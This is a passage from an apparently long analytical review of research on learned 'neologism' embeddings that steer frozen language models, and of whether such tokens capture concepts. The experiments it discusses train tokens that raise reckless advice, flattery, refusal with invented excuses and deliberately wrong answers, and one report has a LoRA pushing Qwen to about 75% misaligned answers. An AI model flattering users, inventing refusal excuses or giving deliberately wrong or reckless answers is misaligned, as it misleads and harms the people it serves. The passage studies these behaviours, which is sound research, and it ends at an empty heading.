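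The confound between toxicity and register would have made a high score ambiguous, but it doesn't by itself explain why the scores were low (0.60 to 0.77, averaged over the question forms). If the two always varied together, in the test pairs as in the training pairs, a word that marked either would have been enough to answer the questions correctly. Having two clues should make the task easier, so the low scores need some other cause. Some of the toxic replies may have been only mildly rude, for example, or the two clues may have pulled the vector in different directions during training.

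An experimenter could find out whether the words mark harassment or forum style by testing them on sentences that have only one of the two. "Your reasoning is beneath contempt" is formal and insulting, while "nah, don't buy it, but fair point" is casual and civil. A word for harassment should apply to the first sentence, and a word for forum style to the second.

### Raising the behaviour on a frozen model

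Whether the words could also bring about the behaviour is a separate question. Africa and Holmes gave the frozen models the new token as the whole system prompt and measured how this changed the probability of a reckless answer (*y*⁺) relative to a safe answer (*y*⁻) to the same request *x*:

$$\text{lift} = \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid \text{token}, x)}{p(y^- \mid \text{token}, x)} - \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}$$

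With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds of the reckless answer by about 2.7. For comparison, an English description, such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice," served as the system prompt. In the questions about examples, this description replaced the token and appeared in quotation marks. The accuracies below are averages over the question forms for the sports and finance traits.

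| Prompt | Accuracy on questions about examples | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| English description | 0.40–0.77 | 4 to 14 nats |
| Trained word, Qwen | 0.92–1.00 | 0.6 to 1.6 nats |
| Trained word, Gemma | 0.75–0.88 | None |
| Trained word, OLMo | 0.94–0.98 | About the same as any one-word prompt |

On Qwen, the trained word multiplied the odds of the reckless answer by between 2 and 5, while the English description multiplied them by at least 55 and at most by more than a million. On OLMo, even the word "thing" raised the odds about as much as the trained word did, so training can't explain the increase there.

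Large lifts can still leave behaviour nearly unchanged, because each probability is for one complete answer and the safe answer may be much more probable to begin with. A lift of 14 nats over a hundred-token answer averages 0.14 nats per token. The original Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 5% of a set of general questions when its system prompt was the English sports description, and to none when it was the finance description.

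The trained words do better than the English descriptions on the questions, but the descriptions do far more to bring about the behaviour. The descriptions' low accuracy is probably due in part to the awkward format, since "Does this trajectory contain 'You give dangerous extreme sports advice.'?" barely makes sense as a question. Format may also explain the words' weak lift, because a lone word is not an instruction in the way that "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" is. A model might ignore "recklessness" as a system prompt too, and running that prompt would show how much of the difference is due to the lack of a full sentence.

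The training material is unlikely to have limited production. Africa and Holmes added a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, to the frozen model and trained it on the same questions, using the English description. Accuracy on the questions rose to 1.00 in every case. On Qwen, the share of misaligned answers under the description rose to 75% for sports and 71% for finance, before any training on harmful answers beyond those used to train the word. But the LoRA had over a million parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the word's two vectors, and it started from a sentence the model already understood. The material can teach a model both to recognise examples and to produce them, but this doesn't show that a single embedding can hold both abilities.

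### Failure on unfamiliar formats

A defender of the concept hypothesis could reply that none of the failures shows that a concept is missing, because each word was tested in a format it was not trained on. The directive-trained words in the sweep had never appeared in a recognition question. The words on the larger models had been trained in the directive, but not alone as a system prompt, which is how the lift experiment used them.

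The reply may be correct, but it also weakens the evidence for the concept hypothesis. People don't have to learn an ordinary word separately for each kind of sentence. Someone who learns "recast" from a definition can follow a request for one, answer a question about one, and complain about one. If a learned embedding works only in the formats it was trained on, it resembles a set of practised responses more than a word, and its successes in those formats are little evidence that it captures a concept. A defender of the hypothesis needs to show that the embedding works in at least one untrained format.

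Two studies show that training in one format can affect another, but neither shows that a word trained to produce a behaviour helps the model recognise that behaviour. Sastre and Rosá trained their tokens on definitions alone, and the recasting token still shifted the tutor's corrections towards recasts, while using the plain word in the same sentence did not. Hewitt and colleagues found that a model could often describe a word trained only on directives.

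*Yo'Chameleon* (Nguyen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test, using images. It trained 16 input vectors to stand for a particular person in Chameleon, a model that reads and generates both text and images. It also trained the output weights for the new tokens, but kept the rest of the model fixed. For ten people, it compared vectors trained on questions about photographs, on generating photographs, and on both.

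| Training | Recognition accuracy | Facial similarity of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.784 | 0.032 |
| Image generation only | 0.108 | 0.225 |
| Both, shared vectors | 0.564 | 0.193 |
| Both, separate vectors for each task | 0.747 | 0.224 |

Vectors trained on one task were useless for the other. Joint training gave a compromise, and doubling the number of shared vectors to 32 did not improve it, so the compromise was not due to a lack of capacity. Guessing "Yes" or "No" would score about 0.5, so the score of 0.108 probably reflects a problem with the answer format more than a failure to recognise the concept: the vectors trained on images stopped the model from giving a usable answer at all.

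The conflict isn't inevitable. *UniCTokens* (2025) reports that one shared set of concept tokens can serve both tasks, and that each task helps the other, when training starts with understanding, uses it to bootstrap generation, and then uses generation to improve understanding. Generating a recognisable face demands far more detail than generating reckless advice, so shared tokens may serve both tasks more easily in text. But Nguyen and colleagues' results support the objection that trained vectors can be tied to their format.

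The results on invented facts are a reason not to rely too much on the objection. The models that Davidson and colleagues trained had never seen a verification question about those facts, but they could answer such questions even before they could supply the facts. Information that gradient descent stores in a whole model is evidently available in new formats. If information in a learned embedding is not, then the embedding differs from ordinary knowledge, and "captured the concept" describes it less well.

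The cleanest experiment would be to train a word on five of the six forms and test it on the sixth, repeating this with each form held out in turn. If words trained without recognition questions can recognise the trait, and words trained without the directive can produce it, the format objection would be much weaker and the concept hypothesis would have support that the existing runs can't provide.

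The recasting token can be tested with less work because its training contained no questions. Human annotators have already classified the tutor's 1,530 replies from the five conditions. By the published percentages, about 466 of the 1,075 replies to faulty answers are recasts. One could show the frozen model each pupil's answer and the tutor's reply, and ask whether the reply uses the ___ technique, filling the blank with the token and, for comparison, with the plain word, the definitions and a nonsense word. The explicit corrections are the best negative examples because they respond to the same errors and differ from recasts mainly in how they correct them.

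### When ordinary words have the same gap

Researchers should measure the gap between recognition and production for ordinary words before counting such a gap against a learned embedding. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested could define concepts and then misapply them, and a model can be better at either recognising examples or producing them. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash misclassified about 18% of examples but failed every task that asked it to construct one. With psychological biases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misclassified about 31% of examples but never failed to produce one.

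The samples are small, with one constructed example per concept, and the tasks were not equally hard. The game-theory tasks added demands such as making every number in a table different, so a model could understand a Nash equilibrium and still fail. For the biases, the examples to classify were Reddit posts on which experts had voted, and some were probably borderline. The models did give wrong answers, but the gaps may be partly due to differences in how hard the tests were.

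Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that avoids some of this problem. They asked nine models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a new conversation whether the text was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with rates ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. This test can be applied to a learned embedding without human labels. If a model writes flattery when asked for ___, but then answers that the text is not ___, the embedding affects requests and questions differently. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because a model could be consistent about the wrong concept.

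*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human baseline and that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The first objection is fair, because without a human baseline it isn't clear how unusual the models' errors are. But this matters less for judging a learned embedding, where the natural baseline is the same model given the concept's ordinary name.

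Newer models have narrowed at least part of the gap. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 1,244 questions that give a familiar word a new meaning in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. But *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models notice when a term occurs in the wrong context, but still can't reliably tell a correct definition from a subtly altered one.

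A model that can't apply a definition in its prompt probably can't apply one compressed into a vector either. If a token trained only on definitions gets a low recognition score, that is therefore little evidence that the embedding failed to capture the concept until the same model has answered the same questions with the definitions in its prompt.

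## New wordings, combinations and tasks

If a learned embedding works like a word, it should work in sentences, combinations and tasks that were not part of its training. Tests of transfer check whether it does.

Success with a new wording is weaker evidence than success with a negation or combination. A vector that always pushed the model towards flattery would produce flattery in any sentence, so a new wording mostly tests whether the vector depends on the exact training sentence. Negations and combinations are harder for such a vector, because the model has to use it differently depending on the surrounding words. A new task can be harder still. The words that Africa and Holmes trained only on requests for "a ___ answer" mostly failed when the task was to recognise the trait.

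### Seven concepts and the gap closed

The main transfer results come from Hewitt and colleagues, who first measured how well their neologisms worked in the sentence used for training. They trained seven words on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, using 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied user requests. They then asked the model 100 other LIMA questions, each followed by "Give me a ___ answer". To score the answers, they counted words or sentences where they could, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate flattery, refusal and wrongness from 1 to 10.

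To compare such different measures, they calculated the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the new word} - \text{default score}}{\text{score of the training answers} - \text{default score}}$$

For short answers, the model's default was 787.1 words, the training answers averaged 90.1, and the new word brought the average down to 54.0:

$$\frac{54.0 - 787.1}{90.1 - 787.1} \approx 105\%$$

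A value above 100% means that the model overshot its training answers, which is not necessarily better.

| Concept | Measure | Default | Training answers | New word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | Words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% |
| Short answer | Words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% |
| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
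| Flattery | Rating | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | Rating | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answer | Rating | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average is 92%, which is impressive control for one vector, though the loss rewarded exactly these answers.

The experiment had no control vectors, but another of its tests provides a partial control. Training for the short-answer word started from "accurate", and asking Gemma for "an accurate answer" reduced the average length to 597 words, closing 27% of the gap. Training for frequent use of "like" started from "single", which closed only 5%. The effect of the frame and starting word therefore varies a lot between concepts, so an experimenter has to measure it for each one.

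Hewitt and colleagues also tried putting ten training examples in the prompt instead of training a word. On five of the concepts, the examples closed 46% of the gap for Gemma, while the trained words closed 101%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, closed 96% with the examples. Training evidently extracted more from the answers than Gemma could from ten of them in a prompt.

### Other wordings

For the same five concepts (all but long and short answers), Hewitt and colleagues then changed the sentence around the word. The new requests included "Answer in a ___ manner" and "Give me an answer which is ___". They compared words trained on a single sentence with words trained on ten affirmative and six negated sentences. In a third version, they added a penalty on the vector's length.

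| Test | One training sentence | Varied training | Varied training, length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| Other wordings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| Negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two words together | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two words, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |

Words trained on one sentence kept about three quarters of their effect in other wordings, so they do not need that exact sentence to work. But one would expect an ordinary adjective to keep more of its effect. It would be surprising if "Answer in a flattering manner" produced much less flattery than "Give me a flattering answer", although Hewitt and colleagues did not test this.

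The rise from 75% to 96% is partly due to direct training, because "Give me an answer which is ___" was one of the ten affirmative training sentences. The varied training also generally ran for about ten times as many steps, so the extra steps, rather than the variety, may explain some of the rise.

Grammar can transfer too. In a handful of sample sentences from *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a model with learned embeddings for an invented noun and its plural mostly produced the singular with "one" and the plural with "two".

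### Negation

The negation scores are 100% minus the gap closed, so a word with no effect would score 100%. A score of 76% means that "Give me a not ___ answer" and a similar request still moved the answers 24% of the way towards the concept.

The model seems to have applied "not" to the new word, at least to the extent of mostly ignoring the word. The words trained on one sentence had never appeared with "not", and a vector that constantly pushed towards flattery would have done so here too. The unfamiliar wording wasn't enough to disable the word either, since the other new wordings removed only about a quarter of its effect. The score doesn't show whether "not" could also make the model less flattering than its default, because the default was already 1.6 on a scale that starts at 1, which left hardly any room to fall.

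The 89% after varied training isn't evidence of transfer, because both negated test sentences were among the six negated training sentences. Hewitt and colleagues had swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those six, so the model was trained to give ordinary answers to the test sentences.

### Two words in one request

With two words in one request, such as "Give me a ___ and ___ answer", the words trained on one sentence closed 52% of the gap on average. This could mean that each word had about half its usual effect, or that the model followed one word and ignored the other, which would average 50%. Some pairs also conflict, since a model can hardly refuse to answer and give a wrong answer at the same time. The paper doesn't report a result for the same pairs in plain English, which would show how much of the shortfall comes from such conflicts.

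Varied training raised the figure to 76%. Adding the length penalty brought it back down to 54%, even though the penalty improved every other score in the table. Hewitt and colleagues don't explain the drop. Without an explanation, the 76% is weak support for the claim that varied training helps a learned word work in combinations.

Requests that assert one word and negate the other, such as "Give me an answer which is not ___, but it is ___", are a stronger test. The words trained on one sentence scored 80% on them. Assuming that the score gives both words equal weight, a model that ignored both would average 50%, with 0% on the asserted word and 100% on the negated one. A model that followed both words but overlooked the "not" would also average 50%. So would one that followed only the second word, because the test negated the first word in some requests and the second in others.

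To score that well, the model must have used each vector differently depending on where the "not" was. In the hallucination experiment, the frame words might have changed the results by themselves. Here the surrounding words mention neither flattery nor sentence length, so they could have affected the results only by changing how the model used the vectors. This is the experiment's best evidence that the model treats its neologisms as words. Margins of error and a breakdown by pair would strengthen it, because a few easy pairs could account for much of an average.

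### Short, numerical and likely answers

In a separate experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together on competing concepts. One word stood for short answers and another for answers with more numbers. The third, "likely", stood for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher average probability than to a reference answer. No ordinary English word has that meaning, so "likely" is closer than flattery to the new vocabulary that neologisms are supposed to provide.

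They compared the words against few-shot prompting, with five training examples in the prompt. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the success rates for the requested concepts, so it is low if any one rate is low.

| Request | Short | Numerical | Likely | Combined, new words | Combined, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 33% | 72% | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Numerical | 5% | 97% | 10% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
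| Likely | 63% | 29% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Short, numerical | 40% | 89% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Short, likely | 66% | 15% | 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical, likely | 4% | 77% | 24% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| All three | 39% | 47% | 67% | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The percentages are for the new words, which beat few-shot prompting on all three concepts together (0.48 to 0.39) entirely because they did better on "likely". They did slightly worse on length (39% against 40%) and much worse on numbers (47% against 87%).

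Only the questions in this test were new. The training data already included every combination, with 60 examples that asked for all three.

It is also unclear what the "likely" word captured. When the request was for a short answer, 72% of the answers were likely, slightly more than when the request was for a likely one. When the request was for a likely answer, 63% were short, so the word may largely mean "short". Hewitt and colleagues reply that the model doesn't simply shorten its answers, because only 4% were short when the request was for a numerical and likely answer. But just 24% of those answers were likely, so the word lost most of its effect when the answers weren't short. It still had some effect, since only 10% were likely when the request was for a numerical answer alone. The word seems to have captured a correlated feature plus a little of the intended concept.

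### Interference from a second word

Words trained separately can interfere with each other. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to young schoolchildren. They used Mistral 7B Instruct and tested both words on 300 LIMA questions.

| Words in the prompt | Average length | Gap closed, short | Child-friendliness (1–10) | Gap closed, child-friendly |
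|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 303.1 words | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| One | 53.0 words | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| Both | 81.7 words | 84.5% | 4.1 | 23.4% |

The word for short answers still worked fairly well in the combination, but the child-friendly word lost about two thirds of its effect. That loss might reflect a limit of the learned embeddings, or a 50-word answer might leave little room for a gentle explanation. Park and colleagues also wrote the two requests in plain English, and each worked well alone (94.8% and 85.7%). Testing the two English requests together would have distinguished these explanations, but they did not do so.

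They did find that the child-friendly word could be modified like an ordinary word. In a published example, the model explained language processing simply when they asked for the word, more technically when they asked for "not" the word, and at greater length, with a list of technical subfields, when they added the prefix "anti-". They infer that the word marks a position on a scale. The example is suggestive, but it is limited evidence because it covers only one question.

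Training can improve how well learned vectors combine. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one vector for each of 15 requirements, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. Each vector was trained to make the frozen model respond as it did to the written instruction. They then fixed those vectors and trained one more to mean "and", using pairs drawn from 11 of the requirements. They reported that the "and" vector also worked with the four requirements left out of its training, and with three requirements at once. But they found it essential for new combinations, which suggests that the other vectors do not combine as freely as ordinary words do.

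### Combining skills

A response can be both flattering and brief, so two independent effects on the output might look like a combination. Sequential operations are a stricter test because the second has to work on the result of the first. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, taught a small Qwen model seven operations on strings of digits, including sorting the digits and adding one to each. They then froze the model and trained new words for two more operations. One shifts the digits to the right, so that 472 becomes 247, and the other turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1.

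Each word consisted of 20 trained vectors, so it was a short soft prompt with a place in the vocabulary rather than a single embedding. Five vectors per word were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the combinations used in training. Accuracy on new combinations increased until words had about 20 vectors and then fell, presumably because words with more vectors overfit the training combinations.

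In each run, Berthon and colleagues left one familiar operation out of training, then tested the new word together with that operation. They also varied how many operations the training examples combined.

| Operations per training example | Odd-even word with an unseen partner | Shift word with an unseen partner |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 46% |
| Up to two | 60% | 72% |
| Up to three | 85% | 72% |

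Every case used 100,000 training examples, so the improvement came from variety, not extra training. This makes it more plausible that variety also helped Hewitt and colleagues' neologisms. But even with the most varied training, the shift word's accuracy ranged from 46% to 92% depending on the word it was paired with.

Berthon and colleagues also combined the two new words without training them together, and got better results than with up to 100 examples of each skill in the prompt. They repeated this in natural language, with words for two patterns of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. A small Llama model could use both patterns in one short text without having been trained on the combination. But the prompts still contained a definition and an example of each pattern, so the learned words did not have to supply the meaning alone.

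A follow-up, *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), found that such success is fragile. It repeated the digit experiment and scored the two orders separately. Accuracy was 12.5% to 13.6% in one order and 44.0% to 89.8% in the other. Over a larger set of digit operations and edits to records, each model's average accuracy was at most 7.6% when it had to apply two learned skills at once. Accuracy was 88% to 100% when the model applied them in two separate steps, with the first result written out.

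The models' limits don't explain all of these failures. On the largest record-editing model, written procedures with worked examples did about as well as applying the two skills in separate steps on 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different fields, while the trained vectors failed on all 18. So the frozen model could usually combine those pairs when given the skills in plain language.

The researchers also trained skills alongside other learned skills, and on two Qwen models the typical pair reached 98.0% and 95.3% accuracy. They then replaced the partner skill with another set of vectors, trained separately for *the same operation*. Every replacement worked at least 90% of the time alone, but accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. If the vectors had represented the operation the way a word does, the two sets would have been synonyms, and swapping them should have made little difference.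 Each skill seems to have adapted to the particular vectors it was trained with.

Position mattered too. An empty gap of 20 positions between a skill and its input disabled 63 of the 66 skills that worked without the gap. A skill can therefore fail in a new prompt for reasons unrelated to its partner or its meaning. These skills were blocks of 20 vectors on small models doing artificial tasks, so single embeddings for flattery or recasting may well be more robust. Nobody seems to have tried the replacement test on them, though it would be easy to train two flattery words from different starting words and check whether they are interchangeable in every sentence and combination.

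### The two towers

Sastre and Rosá trained tokens for the Eiffel Tower and the fictional Austral Tower, then tested whether they transfer to new tasks, such as telling jokes and completing analogies, that the model did not learn from either training article. Two of the ten prompts asked for summaries, and the table combines them in one row.

| Prompt | Eiffel Tower token | Austral Tower token |
|---|---|---|
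| Who built it? | Correct | A false name, plausibly Uruguayan |
| Where is it? | Correct | Correct, with invented details |
| Summarise it | Accurate | Right theme, but false height, date and architect |
| Make a joke about it | A joke about its "angle" | Almost the same joke |
| What could compete with it? | Famous landmarks | Another invented tower |
| Why is it attractive? | Factual reasons | Reasons consistent with the article |
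| Which city is it in? (sentence completion) | Paris | New York |
| City is to tower as New York is to… | Statue of Liberty | Statue of Liberty |
| Material is to tower as stone is to… | A cathedral | A cathedral |

Both tokens had three training passes at the same learning rate, and each article covered its tower's history. If the vectors mainly stored the articles' content, the invented tower's token should have given facts roughly as reliably as the Eiffel Tower token. Only the Eiffel Tower token gave reliable facts, which is consistent with it selecting knowledge the model already had.

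Ordinary words seem to work in a similar way. A name is useful when the model has already learned what it stands for. Berthon and colleagues gave several models three worked examples of a logical operation, then added either its name or a description of it. The name "XOR" helped more than the description, but the name "XNOR", which is much rarer in print, did not help.

The Austral Tower token did store a link between two familiar ideas, a great tower and Montevideo. The loss may explain why it stored this theme but not the details. Knowing that the text is about a celebrated tower in Uruguay helps to predict words on all 35 pages, while knowing the tower's height helps only in the few places that mention it. The model also reads from left to right, so the loss rewarded the vector only for helping to predict words that came after the token in a training passage.

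One vector may still be able to hold a builder, a date and a height. Kuratov and colleagues fitted over a thousand words into a vector, but they trained it on a single text for up to 5,000 steps. Three passes over a long article may be too few to learn details. The experiment therefore supports selection more as a description of what this training does than as a limit on what an embedding can hold.

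The prompts are also easier than they look. One is "Montevideo is related to ___ in the same way that New York is related to", and a model could answer "the Statue of Liberty" even with a nonsense word in the blank. The same goes for the prompt about stone and a cathedral. Sastre and Rosá didn't test a nonsense word or a control vector, and they describe the answers without scoring them, so it's hard to know how many of the ten successes depended on the Eiffel Tower token.

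The invented tower's training text also had "(Austral Tower)" after every occurrence of the token. Gradient descent therefore trained the vector to predict the word "Tower" shortly after itself, and this alone could have been enough for the model to identify the thing as a tower. The bracketed name, which was absent at test time, also gave the model ordinary words from which to predict the rest of each passage, leaving less for the vector to convey. The article compares its tower to the Eiffel Tower, which may be why the two jokes were nearly identical. The article was also in Spanish, whereas the published prompts are in English.

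A cleaner experiment would leave out the name and use two versions of the invented article, identical except for the city, builder, date and height. The experimenter would train a separate token on each version until the loss stopped falling, then ask the model the same questions about each token. Because the model could not have learned these invented facts beforehand, correct answers for both tokens would show that the vectors had stored them. If both tokens produced the same plausible but false answers, the model would be supplying details typical of that kind of landmark.

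## Asking the model what the embedding means

Researchers can ask a frozen model to describe in ordinary words what a new token means. This description is called a self-verbalization. Hewitt and colleagues collected self-verbalizations for their neologisms and tested them with plug-in evaluation, replacing the token with the description and measuring whether the model's behaviour stayed the same.

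The training used only requests for "a ___ answer", so the model was never trained to explain what the word meant. Gemma still described the answers called for by its wrong-answer word as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". A good description could be strong evidence for the concept hypothesis, but the model might also be guessing, describing the starting word, or displaying the behaviour while it talks about it.

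### How self-verbalization and plug-in evaluation work

Shortened, one of the prompts reads: "Before you answer, give a list of 5 synonyms for ___. … Give me a ___ answer." The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask for synonyms, and end with the sentence used in training so that the word acts as it did there.
2. Write the first words of the model's reply for it ("Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms for ___"), so that it goes along with the request.
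3. Put one of the synonyms in the blank, as in "Give me an unrivaled answer", and ask the test questions again.
4. Calculate the share of the gap closed, as for the token itself.

For longer descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues used twelve prompts, made up of four requests in three wordings each: synonyms, a description of ___ responses, the sentiment of the coming answer, and an instruction that would cause the behaviour. They also gave Gemma nearly the same prompts without the new word. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the replies into one instruction, which they tested in place of the new word.

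| Concept | Starting word | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | accurate | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% (voluminous) |
| Short answer | accurate | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% (identical) |
| Single sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% (statement) |
| Frequent "like" | single | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% (single) |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% (unparalleled) |
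| Refusal | single | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% (nonfunctional) |
| Wrong answer | single | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% (tiny) |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the tokens, and single synonyms did much worse. Nearly half of the first-synonym average comes from "statement", the synonym for the single-sentence concept, and without that concept the average falls from 25% to 15%. The best-synonym average of 39% is somewhat inflated too, because Hewitt and colleagues picked each best synonym by its score on this same test.

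The synonym scores are hard to judge because Hewitt and colleagues don't report two comparisons. The score for "Give me a flattering answer" would show how well a correct one-word description can do, and the scores for a set of random adjectives would show how well irrelevant words do.

### "Lack" as a synonym for a short answer

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from an informal experiment with a word trained for one-sentence answers. When asked for ten synonyms of that word, Gemma included "lack". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the project, the researchers first considered this a negative result. Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", and its answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap to the one-sentence target. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to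 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. People see no relation between these words and the token, but the words reliably produce the token's behaviour. Asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma wrote "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The blog post argues that "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, because a plain request for a single sentence doesn't produce this terse tone.

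"Lack" clearly affects both models. But Gemini never received the trained vector, so its short answers show only how it responds to an odd English phrase. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out, so "machine-only" may be too strong.

The rest of Gemma's reply makes it hard to treat "lack" as a description of the vector. The reply defined the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and gave a pronunciation, "ti-ak-o-i". The ten synonyms, which include "no", "absence", "denial" and "void", all fit this invented origin. The vector may have led Gemma to produce "without", since a one-sentence answer comes without the usual explanation. Gemma may also make up a foreign etymology for any unfamiliar token. Asking the same question about an untrained vector would help distinguish these explanations.

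Other words in the same blank had different effects. In the later, more systematic experiment, Gemma gave "text" and "record" as synonyms for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a text answer" cut the average to 17.7 sentences, almost as much as "lack" did, while "a record answer" left it at 42.8. Since an ordinary noun can shorten answers this much, one success in ten suggestions is not very surprising. Testing a hundred random nouns in the blank would show how unusual "lack" is.

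### Traces of the starting word

Many of the synonyms resemble the word that training started from. The short-answer word began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Both vectors fully reproduced the trained behaviour, but the synonyms reflected their starting words. As with prompt waywardness, the words associated with a vector can be a poor guide to what it does.

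This starting-word residue can also inflate the plug-in scores. "Exact" closed 36% of the gap for short answers, but "accurate" alone closed 27%, so only nine points could come from what the vector learned. For the "like" word, the best synonym was the starting word itself.

Other lists look like mixtures of the starting word and the trained concept. For refusal, which also started from "single", the list began with "ineffective" and "unproductive" but ended with "component", "part", "unit" and "segment". For flattery, Gemma gave "unmatched" and "unrivaled" along with "unique" and "individual". "Unmatched" could come from either source, because it is close to both "single" and high praise. Flattering answers also contain words like "unmatched", and a vector that only made superlatives more likely could put them into a list of synonyms as easily as into an answer. This result therefore does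 little to distinguish the concept hypothesis from the output-shift hypothesis.

The starting word does not always leave a residue, though. The long-answer word also started from "accurate", and its synonyms, such as "extensive", "lengthy" and "voluminous", describe long answers well. Park and colleagues started their words from "general" and found no obvious trace of it. Mistral gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple" for the word trained on answers suited to schoolchildren, and "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct" for the word trained on answers under 50 words. Nothing in the training concerned time, so "momentary" and "fleeting" suggest that the vector had come to resemble the English word "short", including its other senses. This fits the view that training selects a concept the model already has.

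Mistral also occasionally invented words for the child-friendly style, including "Poornessily", which it defined as making things easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect these words were attempts at the new token itself, which the model had never learned to output. They report no plug-in scores for any of these descriptions.

### Descriptions that display the behaviour

The long descriptions scored much better than the synonyms, but it is unclear how much of that comes from Gemma's understanding of the word. Every questionnaire prompt ended with "Give me a ___ answer", so Gemma's replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Gemini, which read the replies, could then have inferred the behaviour from those examples.

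Hewitt and colleagues suspect this for the "like" word. Gemma described its ___ responses as focused on individual elements and single thoughts, which again sounds like the starting word. But the replies were full of "like", and Gemini's instruction called for a "solitary, introspective" tone with frequent fillers such as "like" and "you know?". Only the request for fillers relates to the measured behaviour, and Gemini could have got that from the style of the replies. Deleting that request from the instruction would test this. If the 32% disappeared, the content of Gemma's description would have contributed nothing.

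The flattery transcripts suggest the same problem, though Hewitt and colleagues mention it only for the "like" word. In one reply, Gemma described ___ responses as "almost robotic, and often overly formal". In another, it called them a playful way of avoiding a direct answer. Neither describes flattery. Yet Gemma listed compliments as synonyms ("You're simply the best"), and Gemini's instruction, which began by telling the model to praise the user's intelligence or question, closed 100% of the gap.

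A simple control would measure how much Gemini can infer just from answers that show the behavior. The experimenter would give Gemini twelve ordinary answers to "Give me a ___ answer", rather than answers to questions about the word's meaning, and ask it to write an instruction that would produce them. If that instruction also closed about 83% of the gap, the success of the long descriptions would not be evidence that Gemma could explain the word. Gemini could presumably write such an instruction even for a vector that only shifts outputs.

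### Similar effects and different meanings

Even a description that came entirely from Gemma could pass the plug-in test without being correct. A regular customer who asks for "the usual" may get the same drink as one who asks for "black coffee", but the two phrases don't mean the same thing. Similarly, passing the test shows only that two inputs have similar effects on one measure, averaged over the test questions.

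For example, the wrong-answer word was trained on answers from a model that had been told to make them factually wrong, fatally flawed or otherwise incorrect. But Gemini's instruction was to give things like a random word or a string of characters, with no complete sentences. It closed 127% of the gap, more than the token itself, because a random string is not a correct answer. A reader with only this instruction would not learn that the word stood for factual error.

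The refusal word was trained on refusals with made-up excuses. Gemini's instruction described a rigid, evasive style with truncated phrases and strange symbols, and didn't mention refusing or making up excuses. It still closed 76% of the gap, although part of it applied only when the prompt contained a "neologism" placeholder, which the plug-in prompt was supposed to have replaced.

Accurate descriptions can also fail the test. "Lengthy" accurately describes a long answer but closed only 13% of the gap, while "detailed" made the answers slightly shorter. Gemma's default answers were already long, and perhaps no single adjective would have doubled their length. An accurate synonym may therefore fail because of limits on how far a prompt can change the model's output.

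Plug-in evaluation would better distinguish correct descriptions from incorrect ones if it scored every description on all seven measures. A correct description should mainly raise the score for its own concept, but the instructions for wrong answers and refusals both call for fragments and random characters, so each would probably raise both scores. One could also replace the token with each description in negated requests and in questions about examples. If the two mean the same to the model, its responses should agree there, to the extent that it can use the token in those formats.

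### Descriptions from larger models

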